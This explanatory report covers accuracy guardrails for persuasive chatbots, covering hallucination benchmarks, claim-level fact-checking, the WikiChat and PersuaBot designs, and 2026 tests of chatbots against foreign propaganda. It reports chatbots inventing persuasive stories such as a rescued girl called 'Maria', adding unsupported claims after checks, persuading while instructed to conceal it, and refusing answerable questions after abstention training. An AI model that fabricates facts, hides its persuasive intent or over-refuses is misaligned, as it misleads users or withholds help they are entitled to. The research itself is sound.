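# Guardrails for accurate retrieval in LLM chatbots: how they are built and how reliably they keep persuasive output factual

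## What an accuracy guardrail is and how factual accuracy is measured

An accuracy guardrail is any part of a chatbot system meant to stop it from stating false or unsupported facts. Guardrails matter a great deal in chatbots that try to change people's minds, such as a campaign's chatbot or one that argues people out of a conspiracy theory. These chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, and few people stop mid-conversation to check them. However, a chatbot held to accurate claims may persuade less. Guardrails may also be less effective when a chatbot uses tailoring, or personalization, which means fitting a response to a user's views, profile, history or remarks.

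### What a language model knows, and how often it guesses

These chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The system picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step until the response is complete. In a second round of training, developers train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model stores what it has learned about the world in billions of numerical parameters, with no index of facts and no dependable record of their sources. It therefore produces a false date by the same procedure as a correct one, in equally good grammar and often in an equally confident tone.

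The way developers test models can make this worse. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that says so when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in earlier work, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *AA-Omniscience* to build a test that penalises wrong answers. They wrote the paper for Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The test's questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

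From these grades the firm computes what it calls a hallucination rate, hallucination being the usual word for a model's invented facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, to the questions it fails to get right. It excludes correct answers, so it is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

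The leading models of late 2026 differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (the lowest of any model), 11% for the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

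Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42 in every hundred is about five wrong answers. Argon answered only 48% correctly but gave about two wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that answered 65% correctly and had a rate of 59% would give about 21. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and still give more wrong answers, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks second of all models for the share it answers correctly. The rates also change quickly. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and the next.

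Builders therefore have good reason not to rely on a model's memory alone. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers on the test's page, at 68%, so even it fails to answer about a third of these deliberately difficult questions correctly. Training data also stops at some date, and a fact recalled from memory comes with no document to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that memory still matters when a search tool is available, because a model that does not recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing.

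The guessing rates are a poor predictor of how much a persuasive chatbot will get wrong, because the tasks differ. In the test, the model answers short questions with fixed answers and is invited to decline, while a persuasive chatbot chooses its own claims and is instructed to win someone over.

### Five places for a guardrail

A builder can intervene at five points, and can combine them.

- The document store: software searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds as the basis for its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
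- The system prompt: the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually does not see, tell the model to use only accurate claims or to admit when it does not know.
- A check on the draft: a further step compares the draft response with evidence and removes or rewrites whatever fails, before the user sees it.
- Training: developers adjust the model itself so that it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong.
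- The internal activations: software alters the numbers the model computes while it is producing a response, in order to steer the output toward accurate statements.

Training or instructing a model to decline questions may make it decline too many. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, some of which the models should have refused. A plain instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined, but it also made them refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered.

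Models without such special instruction vary just as widely. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models can describe people, places and other entities, two small models had the same breadth of knowledge, with 38.8% of each one's responses matching the reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer more often than Gemma-2-9B, and 30% of its responses were hallucinations, compared with 58.67% of Gemma's. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions. Developers can produce such refusals in several ways. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compared prompting and training with methods that check whether a model's answers are consistent or that use other models.

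When a persuasive chatbot declines to make a claim, it loses a chance to persuade. Document stores and draft checks are attractive partly because they can replace an unsupported claim with a supported one.

### Scoring a response claim by claim

Unlike a quiz, a conversation has no answer key, so researchers measure accuracy by breaking each response into claims, which are single statements that a checker can rate as true or false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest exercise of this kind, which used four steps to score 466,769 claims from a set of political persuasion experiments.

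1. A language model, GPT-4o, read each chatbot message and listed the claims in it that someone could check.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked for evidence on each claim.
3. The same model rated the claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it used.
4. The researchers counted every claim rated above 50 as accurate, worked out the share of accurate claims in each conversation, and averaged those shares across conversations.

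The last step involves choices that affect the result. Averaging by conversation gives a chat with two claims the same weight as a chat with 25, and leaves out chats with no claims. Other researchers skip the cut-off and report the average rating, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They used a search-connected model from Perplexity to rate 95,705 claims on the same 0 to 100 scale. Another cut-off treats ratings below 40 as low accuracy. A claim rated 45 counts as inaccurate under the earlier cut-off but not as low accuracy under this one, so percentages from two studies may not be comparable even on the same scale.

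The number of false claims a user sees depends on claim density as well as accuracy. Claim density, which some papers call information density, is the number of checkable claims in a conversation. A chatbot that makes 25 claims at 80% accuracy gives its user five false claims, while one that makes five claims at 60% accuracy gives two.

All this depends on a checker that is itself a language model. To test theirs, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers and gave them 198 chatbot messages, chosen so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the average accuracy from 0 to 100. The fact-checkers counted the claims in each message and scored their accuracy, and the researchers compared the average of the two fact-checkers' figures with the model's. The correlation was r = 0.84 for accuracy and r = 0.87 for claim counts, where 1 means a perfect positive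 linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

This is close agreement, but it is better evidence for comparisons between chatbots than for any chatbot's absolute accuracy. Correlation ignores constant error, so a checker that rated every message ten points too high would get the same r. The even spread of messages probably raised the correlation, since messages that range from wholly false to wholly true are easier to rank than messages that all sit near 80. All 198 messages came from one model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so applying the result to other models' claims is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

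### Grounded, true and misleading

A claim is grounded when the retrieved documents support it. A grounded claim can still be false, because the documents may contain errors, and they may also leave out claims that are true.

Take an invented case. A chatbot is arguing that a city should scrap its night buses, and it has retrieved a council report and a newspaper article. It writes: "Night-bus ridership fell by 30% last year. The service costs the city £4 million a year. The neighbouring city dropped its night buses in 2024, and every night bus here is over fifteen years old." Suppose a checker with access to better sources than the chatbot had rates the four claims like this:

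| Claim | Grounded? | What is true | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership fell by 30% last year | Yes, in the council report | The claim is correct | 95 |
| The service costs £4 million a year | Yes, in the newspaper article | The city's accounts show £2.5 million | 20 |
| The neighbouring city dropped its night buses in 2024 | No | The claim is correct | 90 |
| Every night bus is over fifteen years old | No | About half of them are | 45 |

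Two of the four claims are grounded and two are accurate by the above-50 rule, but they are not the same two. The average rating is 62.5, and one of the four claims is rated below 40.

If a guardrail then deletes every ungrounded claim, the claims about ridership and cost remain. The response is now fully grounded, but its average rating drops to 57.5 because the guardrail removed a true claim and kept one that repeats a newspaper's mistake. A stricter draft check of the same kind would not help, because the error is in the document store.

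A guardrail that deletes false claims scores better. It leaves the claims about the ridership figure and the neighbouring city, which average 92.5. But suppose that roadworks closed half the routes for seven months and caused almost all of the fall in ridership. The user would wrongly conclude, from true statements alone, that residents have lost interest in the night buses. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Claim-level scoring can't detect it because the checker rates each claim separately, not the conclusion the user draws from them.

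### Measuring persuasion

To find out how much a guardrail reduces a chatbot's persuasiveness, researchers also need to measure how far the chatbot changes people's minds. They usually ask people to rate their opinion on a numerical scale, have them talk to the chatbot, and then ask the same question again. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives the full wording of one such scale. Participants read a policy and answered "Do you oppose or support this policy?" on a slider from 0 to 100. They used two more sliders to rate whether the policy would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The attitude score is the average of the three answers, with the "bad idea" answer reversed.

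Only part of the change between the first score and the second comes from the chatbot. People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and thinking about an issue for ten minutes can shift an opinion on its own. A control group answers the same questions without having a persuasive conversation, which shows how much change to expect anyway. If average support rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the chatbot, and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues used essentially this method, comparing average opinion after the conversation with average opinion in the control group and adjusting for each person's starting view to make the estimate more precise.

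What a control group does depends on what the experiment is testing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a warning label weakens persuasion, so their control group talked to the same chatbot without a label. Attitudes in that group moved by 12.6 points. This is a before-and-after change that doesn't subtract the drift that would have occurred without the chatbot.

Relative figures also cause confusion. An effect of 12 percentage points is two points larger than an effect of 10, or 20% larger in relative terms, and reports of the same experiment may use either number.

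An easier approach is to ask people how persuasive or well argued the chatbot seemed, but their ratings can wrongly suggest that one chatbot is more persuasive than another. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues had the standard version of GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. Yet belief rose by 11.9 points among those who heard the case for it and fell by 12.9 points among those who heard the case against it, and the difference in size between these changes was well within chance.

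People are not much better at noticing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants and hide that it was doing so, and a third of the participants had read those instructions beforehand. Average support for the policies rose from 50.1 to 60.7 across the whole sample. On average, participants disagreed that their conversation partner had tried to manipulate them, with a mean rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

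## WikiChat: a chatbot that may state only what retrieved text supports

A chatbot that retrieves documents can still make claims they don't support. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat combined GPT-4 with web search, yet Liu, Zhang and Liang found that only 58.7% of the facts in its answers were supported by what it retrieved. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues at Stanford University, 2023) cites that result and describes a much stricter system. WikiChat converses on any subject, treats the English Wikipedia as its standard of truth, and uses a claim from the model's memory only if it can find a Wikipedia passage that supports it. The models it uses are now old, but its design is still a clear example of a strict retrieval guardrail.

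### The seven stages

WikiChat gathers facts in two ways at once. A Wikipedia search supplies facts the model never learned, and the model's answer from memory supplies relevant points the search might miss. A language model carries out every stage except the search, with a different prompt for each.

Suppose a user asks in April 2023 who won that year's Australian Open men's tennis final, and by what score. The steps below are invented for illustration, but GPT-4 did make the two false claims in them when the researchers tested it on this match.

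1. **Write a search query.** The model writes "2023 Australian Open men's singles final" and adds a time: a particular year, "recent", or "none" if the date does not matter. Here it chooses 2023.
2. **Retrieve and filter.** Search software returns three passages of up to 120 words each, favouring those that fit the chosen time. The model reduces each passage to bullet points that bear on the query and drops the rest. It keeps two facts: Novak Djokovic beat Stefanos Tsitsipas 6–3, 7–6, 7–6, and this was his tenth Australian Open title.
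3. **Answer from memory.** Meanwhile the model answers without seeing any documents: "Djokovic beat Tsitsipas 6–4, 6–2, 6–3 for his eleventh Australian Open title. He had missed the tournament the year before."
4. **Split the answer into claims.** The model rewrites the answer as four statements that make sense on their own. "He" becomes "Djokovic", and "the year before" becomes "2022".
5. **Check each claim.** The software retrieves two passages for each claim. The model reasons through them and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or contain too little information to tell. Only supported claims survive, so the wrong score and the eleventh title go, while the winner's name and the missed tournament stay.
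6. **Write a draft.** The model combines the bullet points from stage 2 with the surviving claims from stage 5.
7. **Refine it.** The model scores the draft from 0 to 100 for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, then rewrites it. The user reads that Djokovic won 6–3, 7–6, 7–6 for his tenth title, a year after missing the tournament.

The fact about 2022 came from the model's memory, and a system that only searched would have left it out. In the GPT-4 version, 27% of the claims in the final replies came from the model's memory, and the rest came from the search in stages 1 and 2.

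When the search finds nothing relevant and no claim survives the check, WikiChat skips the draft and sends "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the refining stage. In the researchers' tests, this happened in about 1% of replies on popular topics, but 18% on recent topics and 19% on obscure ones.

### Accuracy with simulated and real users

Semnani and colleagues suspected that ordinary tests made chatbots look better than they were, because people tend to pick familiar topics, which models already handle well. They chose 20 topics from each of three groups: Wikipedia's most viewed articles, articles with fewer than 1,000 views, and the articles that people edited most in early 2023, after the models' training data ended. They gave GPT-4 only an article's title and first sentence and had it play a curious user who asked follow-up questions. Each conversation had five chatbot replies.

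GPT-4 then split the replies into claims, and three crowdworkers judged each of the 5,974 claims against passages from Wikipedia. When the crowdworkers found too little information in the passages, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat with GPT-4 | Small LLaMA model alone | WikiChat with small LLaMA model |
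|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9 | 98.8 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| Obscure | 56.0 | 94.6 | 21.2 | 87.1 |
| Recent | 47.5 | 98.5 | 17.7 | 90.9 |
| All | 66.1 | 97.3 | 40.9 | 91.1 |

The paper's "factual accuracy" metric measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim, since the researchers assumed that Wikipedia is right. The gains come almost entirely from obscure and recent topics. This matters for a persuasive chatbot, which may have to argue about last week's news or a local policy that few people have written about.

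WikiChat reached these figures while making more claims per reply than GPT-4 alone, 3.6 against 2.5. At the measured rates, WikiChat makes about one unsupported claim in every ten replies, compared with eight or nine for GPT-4. Atlas, an earlier retrieval-based system, made claims that were 88.8% accurate, but it made only 1.4 per reply and often gave a single sentence where the user wanted detail. When GPT-4 rated how informative the replies were, Atlas scored 2.8 out of 5 and WikiChat scored 4.6.

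In a user study, 40 participants each chatted about a recent topic of their choice with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which. WikiChat's claims were 97.9% accurate and GPT-4's 42.9%, but participants rated WikiChat's replies only slightly higher, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Some who praised GPT-4 had not noticed that it gave them several plausible but false statements. Six people complained that WikiChat had not answered some of their requests directly, but Wikipedia did not contain the information they wanted.

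These comparisons exaggerate what the claim check adds, because GPT-4 on its own had no search tool. The researchers also excluded persuasion from the paper's scope, though the later PersuaBot system addressed it. WikiChat had no information about its users beyond the conversation.

### What the checking costs

The GPT-4 version of WikiChat took 26.6 seconds to reply on average, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone, and five participants complained about the wait. Each claim cost 19.6 cents instead of 0.7. At 3.6 claims per reply, a reply cost about 70 cents, compared with less than two cents for an unchecked one.

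WikiChat is expensive because it runs the model many times for each reply. In a Stanford lecture, *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*, Lam and Semnani count five runs, plus one for each retrieved passage and one for each claim. With three passages and the average of 2.4 claims in an answer the model writes from memory, the total is about ten runs per reply.

Semnani and colleagues cut most of this cost by training a small LLaMA model to imitate 37,499 recorded steps of the GPT-4 version. The small model (last column of the table) replied in 7.6 seconds and cost almost nothing to run on the researchers' own hardware, but overall it was about six percentage points less accurate than the GPT-4 version.

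### Where the design can fail

WikiChat deletes a true claim when its search fails to find a passage that supports it, and the paper's figures suggest that this was common. On popular topics, crowdworkers found support in Wikipedia for 94.9% of GPT-4's claims. When GPT-4 answered from memory inside WikiChat, with the same prompt and topics, only 80.1% of its claims passed the system's check. The conversations were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that WikiChat discarded about one supported claim in six. The checker, rather than the search, may have caused some of those losses.

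Relevant passages can be hard to find even for people who know where to look. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to look for statements in an article that other Wikipedia articles contradict. The editors found 64.7% more of them with a purpose-built AI tool, which looks up evidence and flags suspicious statements, than with search engines and chatbots of their choice. The sample is small, but the difference shows how much an ordinary search can miss.

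The same study measured how often the chatbot's source, Wikipedia, contradicts itself. The researchers ran the tool on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true rate of contradiction is probably higher, because the tool misses some cases. The figure also leaves out errors that no other article contradicts.

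For example, one Wikipedia article correctly dates the creation of the duchy of Châtellerault, a French noble title, to 1515, while a table in another puts it 23 years earlier. WikiChat checks each claim against at most two passages, so it could approve either date, depending on which article its search returned. The test sets used to measure automatic fact-checkers have the same weakness. Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in one of them, FEVEROUS.

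A passage can also be accurate but out of date. Lam and Semnani describe a chatbot that told a user in March 2023 that the television series *House of the Dragon* "is expected to win" a Golden Globe in January 2023, because it had retrieved a December 2022 report about award nominations. WikiChat therefore attaches a time to each search and puts the current date in its prompts, but these steps help only when someone has updated the source.

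The checker can misjudge whether a passage supports a claim even when it has the right passage. In the lecture, Lam and Semnani reported that the best automatic method of the time, which used ChatGPT, had an F1 score of 83.2%. F1 falls both when a checker misses cases and when it raises false alarms. They commented on the slide, "Not so good!" The WikiChat team therefore used people to measure accuracy, although the chatbot itself has to rely on a model.

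The Wikipedia study by Semnani and colleagues gives a newer figure for a harder task, deciding whether anything in the whole encyclopedia contradicts a given fact. The best automatic system scored 75.1% on AUROC, the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen contradicted fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers had picked facts that already looked doubtful, so the score does not translate into an error rate for everyday claims. Even so, about half of the tool's 44 alarms in the random sample were false, which is a good reason to have a person review its results where a mistake would be serious.

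The last weak point is the final rewrite, because WikiChat checks nothing after it. The prompt forbids new information, but the model sometimes adds it anyway. When a user asked whether the characters in the film *M3GAN* face any ethical dilemmas, the earlier stages found nothing, so the draft reply was "Sorry, I'm not sure". The refining stage changed this to a claim that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, followed by an excuse about not wanting to spoil the plot. A chatbot instructed to persuade would probably be even more likely to replace an admission of ignorance with an informed-sounding answer. A builder could run the claim check again on the finished reply, but users would wait longer for it.

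Commercial products also produce claims that their sources do not support. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of these claims had no citation, and only a small fraction involved fabrication. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages and related searches. One in nine is far better than the figure for Bing Chat in 2023, though the two studies examined different products.

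### Two tests of public chatbots in 2026

Most people use chatbots that search the open web, where anyone can publish, including governments that want to mislead. NPR, the American public broadcaster, tested such chatbots with the help of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question asking whether it had happened and one that assumed it was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

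NPR checked whether each response began by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that passed all three tests counted as a debunking, and anything less counted as some form of failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of the 180 responses fell short.

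NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines gave users nothing that challenged the false story. A search engine failed this test when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually did not.

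Some of the failed answers were partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded, which suggests that bad documents contributed to its failures.

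NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of answers to Mandarin questions and 24% of answers to English ones. It attributed the gap to differences in the sources available in each language and the systems the chatbots rely on. Except for the Chinese chatbots' 53%, these rates are lower than the 35% of false answers in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), but each study tested different claims, so the lower rates do not establish that chatbots have improved.

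The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact was much more pessimistic in August 2026, concluding that people cannot rely on chatbot models as a foolproof way to check claims, especially in breaking news. From February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims they were investigating, just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. They phrased the questions neutrally, as a reader might. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, some of them shared by several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

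### Why the verdicts differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to. NPR reports a rate, while Full Fact reports 39 errors without saying how many questions it asked. Those errors could be a large or small share of the answers, so they don't show that the models did worse than in NPR's test.

Full Fact's questions were also harder for a system that depends on retrieval. Its reporters deliberately asked before their own correction was available, when there may have been little for a search to find, whereas NPR's stories had been circulating for up to seven months and at least some had drawn public rebuttals. Full Fact's second round of questions supports this explanation. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the fact check was online, and several other wrong answers were also corrected, often with a citation to Full Fact. Morgan Wack, a researcher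 at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Six of the 39 errors still came from the second round, including those of two Gemini models that called a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real.

The kind of claim matters as well. Of the 33 errors that Full Fact lists from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos. A text search can help check whether Ukraine shelled a monastery, but it is much less useful for working out where someone filmed an unlabelled clip of a fire, unless somebody has already written about the clip.

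The companies objected that Full Fact had tested their models through the developer API, not the public apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. Google's later test is weak evidence because the fact checks were online by then. Its complaint about outdated models is only partly right, since the newest of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made seven of the 33 errors from before publication. NPR had tested the products as the public uses them, so its result is the better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen that July.

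Finally, the two organisations counted different things as errors. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact recorded this as a major error. NPR would probably have counted the answer as a debunking, because it judged the central claim and did not check every sentence.

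A chatbot that followed WikiChat's rule would handle some of these cases better. It would have no passage to confirm that the Ryanair picture was real, so it would have to drop the claim and say it wasn't sure. But the rule would not have stopped the claim about King Charles if the fake articles had been in the document store.

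## PersuaBot: replacing a persuader's unsupported claims with retrieved facts

A chatbot that drops every claim it cannot support, as WikiChat does, may have few persuasive claims left. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that asked for donations to Save the Children and invented a girl called Maria, whom it said the charity had rescued from poverty. A claim check would remove her story, which was the most moving part of the appeal.

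The team came from KDDI Research in Japan and Stanford University and included two of WikiChat's designers. Their system, PersuaBot, keeps the purpose of such a passage but replaces its contents with facts from a document store. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the system needs no training on earlier persuasive conversations.

### How the replacement works

PersuaBot handles a passage's purpose, which the paper calls its strategy, separately from its facts. In the paper's main example, a user says they may not understand complex international situations and asks what Save the Children does.

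1. **Write a draft.** The model replies as it would without a guardrail. It writes that the charity works in over 100 countries, then tells the story of Maria, who left school to help her family and returned thanks to the charity. It ends by saying that a donation can help more children like her.
2. **Label the strategies.** The model divides the draft into passages and writes a short label for the purpose of each. Here the labels are "share the organization's reach and impact", "tell an impact story" and "emphasize the impact of donation". The model makes up the labels as it goes, so they can suit any subject.
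3. **Check the claims.** The system checks each claim against the document store, much as WikiChat does. The 100 countries pass and Maria fails. The system skips the appeal for a donation because it finds no factual claim there.
4. **Search for a substitute.** The model looks at the failed passage and its label, and writes a query for the kind of information the passage was meant to provide. A search for Maria would probably find nothing useful, so it asks for inspiring stories of children the charity has saved. This turns up Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, 16, whom a landmine injured while they were collecting firewood in Yemen.
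5. **Look up the user's question.** At the same time, another part of the system searches for an answer to what the user asked. It finds a statement that the charity has saved more than a billion children.
6. **Write the reply.** The model receives the strategies and the facts found for each, and writes a new reply. The prompt tells it to use every strategy and add no other facts. The user reads about the billion children and the two sisters, who recovered with the charity's help, and then a request to help more children like them.

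The draft's closing appeal also mentioned Maria, so rewriting the whole reply keeps it consistent. But as in WikiChat, nothing checks the final reply.

When the search finds no substitute, PersuaBot drops the strategy and sends the developer a report. One simulated user asked how Save the Children promotes gender equality in education. The draft named two programmes, but the system found too little information and dropped the passage. The report listed the missing topic, and the researchers added text about it from the charity's website. PersuaBot could then answer with the story of Roja, a five-year-old who attends one of the charity's centres in Cambodia.

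### Ratings from 160 people

Furumai and colleagues tested PersuaBot and three other chatbots on 160 crowd workers, 40 for each chatbot. Each worker played a potential donor, replied to the chatbot eleven times, and then rated it from 1 to 5. The other three chatbots were GPT-3.5 on its own, the WikiChat design with the charity's website as its document store, and a persuader that other researchers had built by hand for this charity in 2022. All four ran on GPT-3.5. To measure accuracy, crowd workers checked 465 claims from the conversations against the charity's documents.

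| System | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Claims the documents support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.5 | 76.1 |
| Hand-built persuader | 3.3 | 79.9 |
| WikiChat design | 3.1 | 88.8 |

PersuaBot scored highest in both persuasiveness and accuracy. If the paper's "±" figures are standard deviations, its lead in persuasiveness over the WikiChat design and the hand-built persuader is larger than chance would be likely to produce. Its lead of 0.4 over plain GPT-3.5 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the two may be equally persuasive. In accuracy, PersuaBot's 18-point lead over GPT-3.5 is convincing, but its 5.5-point lead over the WikiChat design is not, because each system's figure is based on little more than 100 claims on average.

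The researchers also ran a larger set of conversations with simulated users, and crowd workers rated persuasiveness in twelve combinations of task, user type and underlying model. PersuaBot scored higher than the plain model in five of them, lower in five, and the same in two. The WikiChat design scored lower than the plain model in all twelve, by 0.7 points on average. Replacing claims therefore seems not to have lowered rated persuasiveness, while the system that deletes them was rated considerably less persuasive.

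One worker complained that they had to coax positive facts about the charity out of the WikiChat design. In a simulated conversation about visiting Japan, a user asked it for video games or manga that showcase Japanese culture. It said it wasn't sure and repeated, almost word for word, its earlier suggestions of tea ceremonies, temples and kimonos.

However, the two systems in the experiment differ in more than how they treat a failed claim. PersuaBot's final prompt lists strategies to carry out, and the WikiChat design has no such list, which may explain some of PersuaBot's advantage. PersuaBot may also have made more claims, which would help because, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, prompting a chatbot for facts has made it more persuasive in other experiments. Furumai and colleagues give only the total number of claims, so we can't tell whether PersuaBot made more. It would be fairer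 to compare PersuaBot with a version that keeps the list of strategies but deletes failed claims.

### Accuracy with resistant users

A language model played two types of simulated user. "Soft" users were open to persuasion, while "tough" users were unfriendly, sceptical or uninterested. The model played 20 of each type in three tasks: donating to Save the Children, travelling to Japan, and taking more care over respiratory diseases such as COVID-19 and flu. This produced 400 conversations with chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and 400 with chatbots based on Meta's Llama 3.

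Furumai and colleagues report that accuracy tends to fall with tough users. They suggest that this is partly because the chatbots try to present facts that suit these users' preferences, which would be a serious problem for tailored persuasion. The table gives the percentage of claims that the documents supported, first with soft users and then with tough ones.

| Task and model | PersuaBot | WikiChat design | Model alone |
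|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, GPT-3.5 | 100.0 → 91.0 | 100.0 → 83.3 | 79.2 → 64.4 |
| Charity, Llama 3 | 93.0 → 94.8 | 85.0 → 96.7 | 72.4 → 89.2 |
| Travel, GPT-3.5 | 97.2 → 96.6 | 87.7 → 83.9 | 83.3 → 84.9 |
| Travel, Llama 3 | 90.0 → 90.0 | 90.9 → 66.8 | 87.9 → 80.5 |
| Health, GPT-3.5 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 94.6 → 92.1 | 80.2 → 81.9 |
| Health, Llama 3 | 97.5 → 95.9 | 93.5 → 76.7 | 89.8 → 85.1 |

For PersuaBot, the statement depends almost entirely on the charity task with GPT-3.5, where support fell by nine points. In the other five rows, its accuracy changed by less than two points. The models on their own show no consistent pattern either. In the charity task with Llama 3, every system was more accurate with tough users than with soft ones.

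The statement fits the WikiChat design much better. That design's accuracy fell in five of the six rows, and from 92% to 83% on average. The researchers examined its false claims and found that the model kept producing persuasive text after the check had removed its claims, so it made up more, much as WikiChat did when asked about *M3GAN*. With Llama 3 and tough users, the WikiChat design was less accurate than the unguarded model on the travel task (66.8% against 80.5%) and the health task (76.7% against 85.1%). A guardrail that removes a persuader's claims without replacing them can therefore make its output less accurate.

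The paper also states that PersuaBot had the highest accuracy in every experiment, but its table shows two exceptions, both with Llama 3. The WikiChat design was more accurate with tough users in the charity task and with soft users in the travel task. Each Llama 3 figure is based on about 100 claims on average, so these leads of one or two points amount to one or two claims. Where it led in the charity task, the WikiChat design was 96.7% accurate but scored 2.2 for persuasiveness, the lowest in the study.

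The simulated tough users were an imperfect stand-in for resistant people. In the charity task, they were instructed to refuse to donate after a certain number of replies, whatever the chatbot wrote. They also revealed more of their thoughts and feelings than real people did, which gave PersuaBot more to tailor its replies to than it would often have in practice. Some real users revealed little and simply refused to donate, and PersuaBot then tended to repeat itself.

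When PersuaBot tailors its replies, a claim check can approve a fact that doesn't apply to the person reading it, a risk the accuracy figures don't measure. In one simulated conversation, a tough user said they would rather spend their money on themselves. PersuaBot replied that donating through an IRA, an American retirement account, is tax-free and counts toward the minimum sum that savers must withdraw each year. This is a real benefit, but only for older Americans who have such an account.

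### Whose documents, and what the ratings leave out

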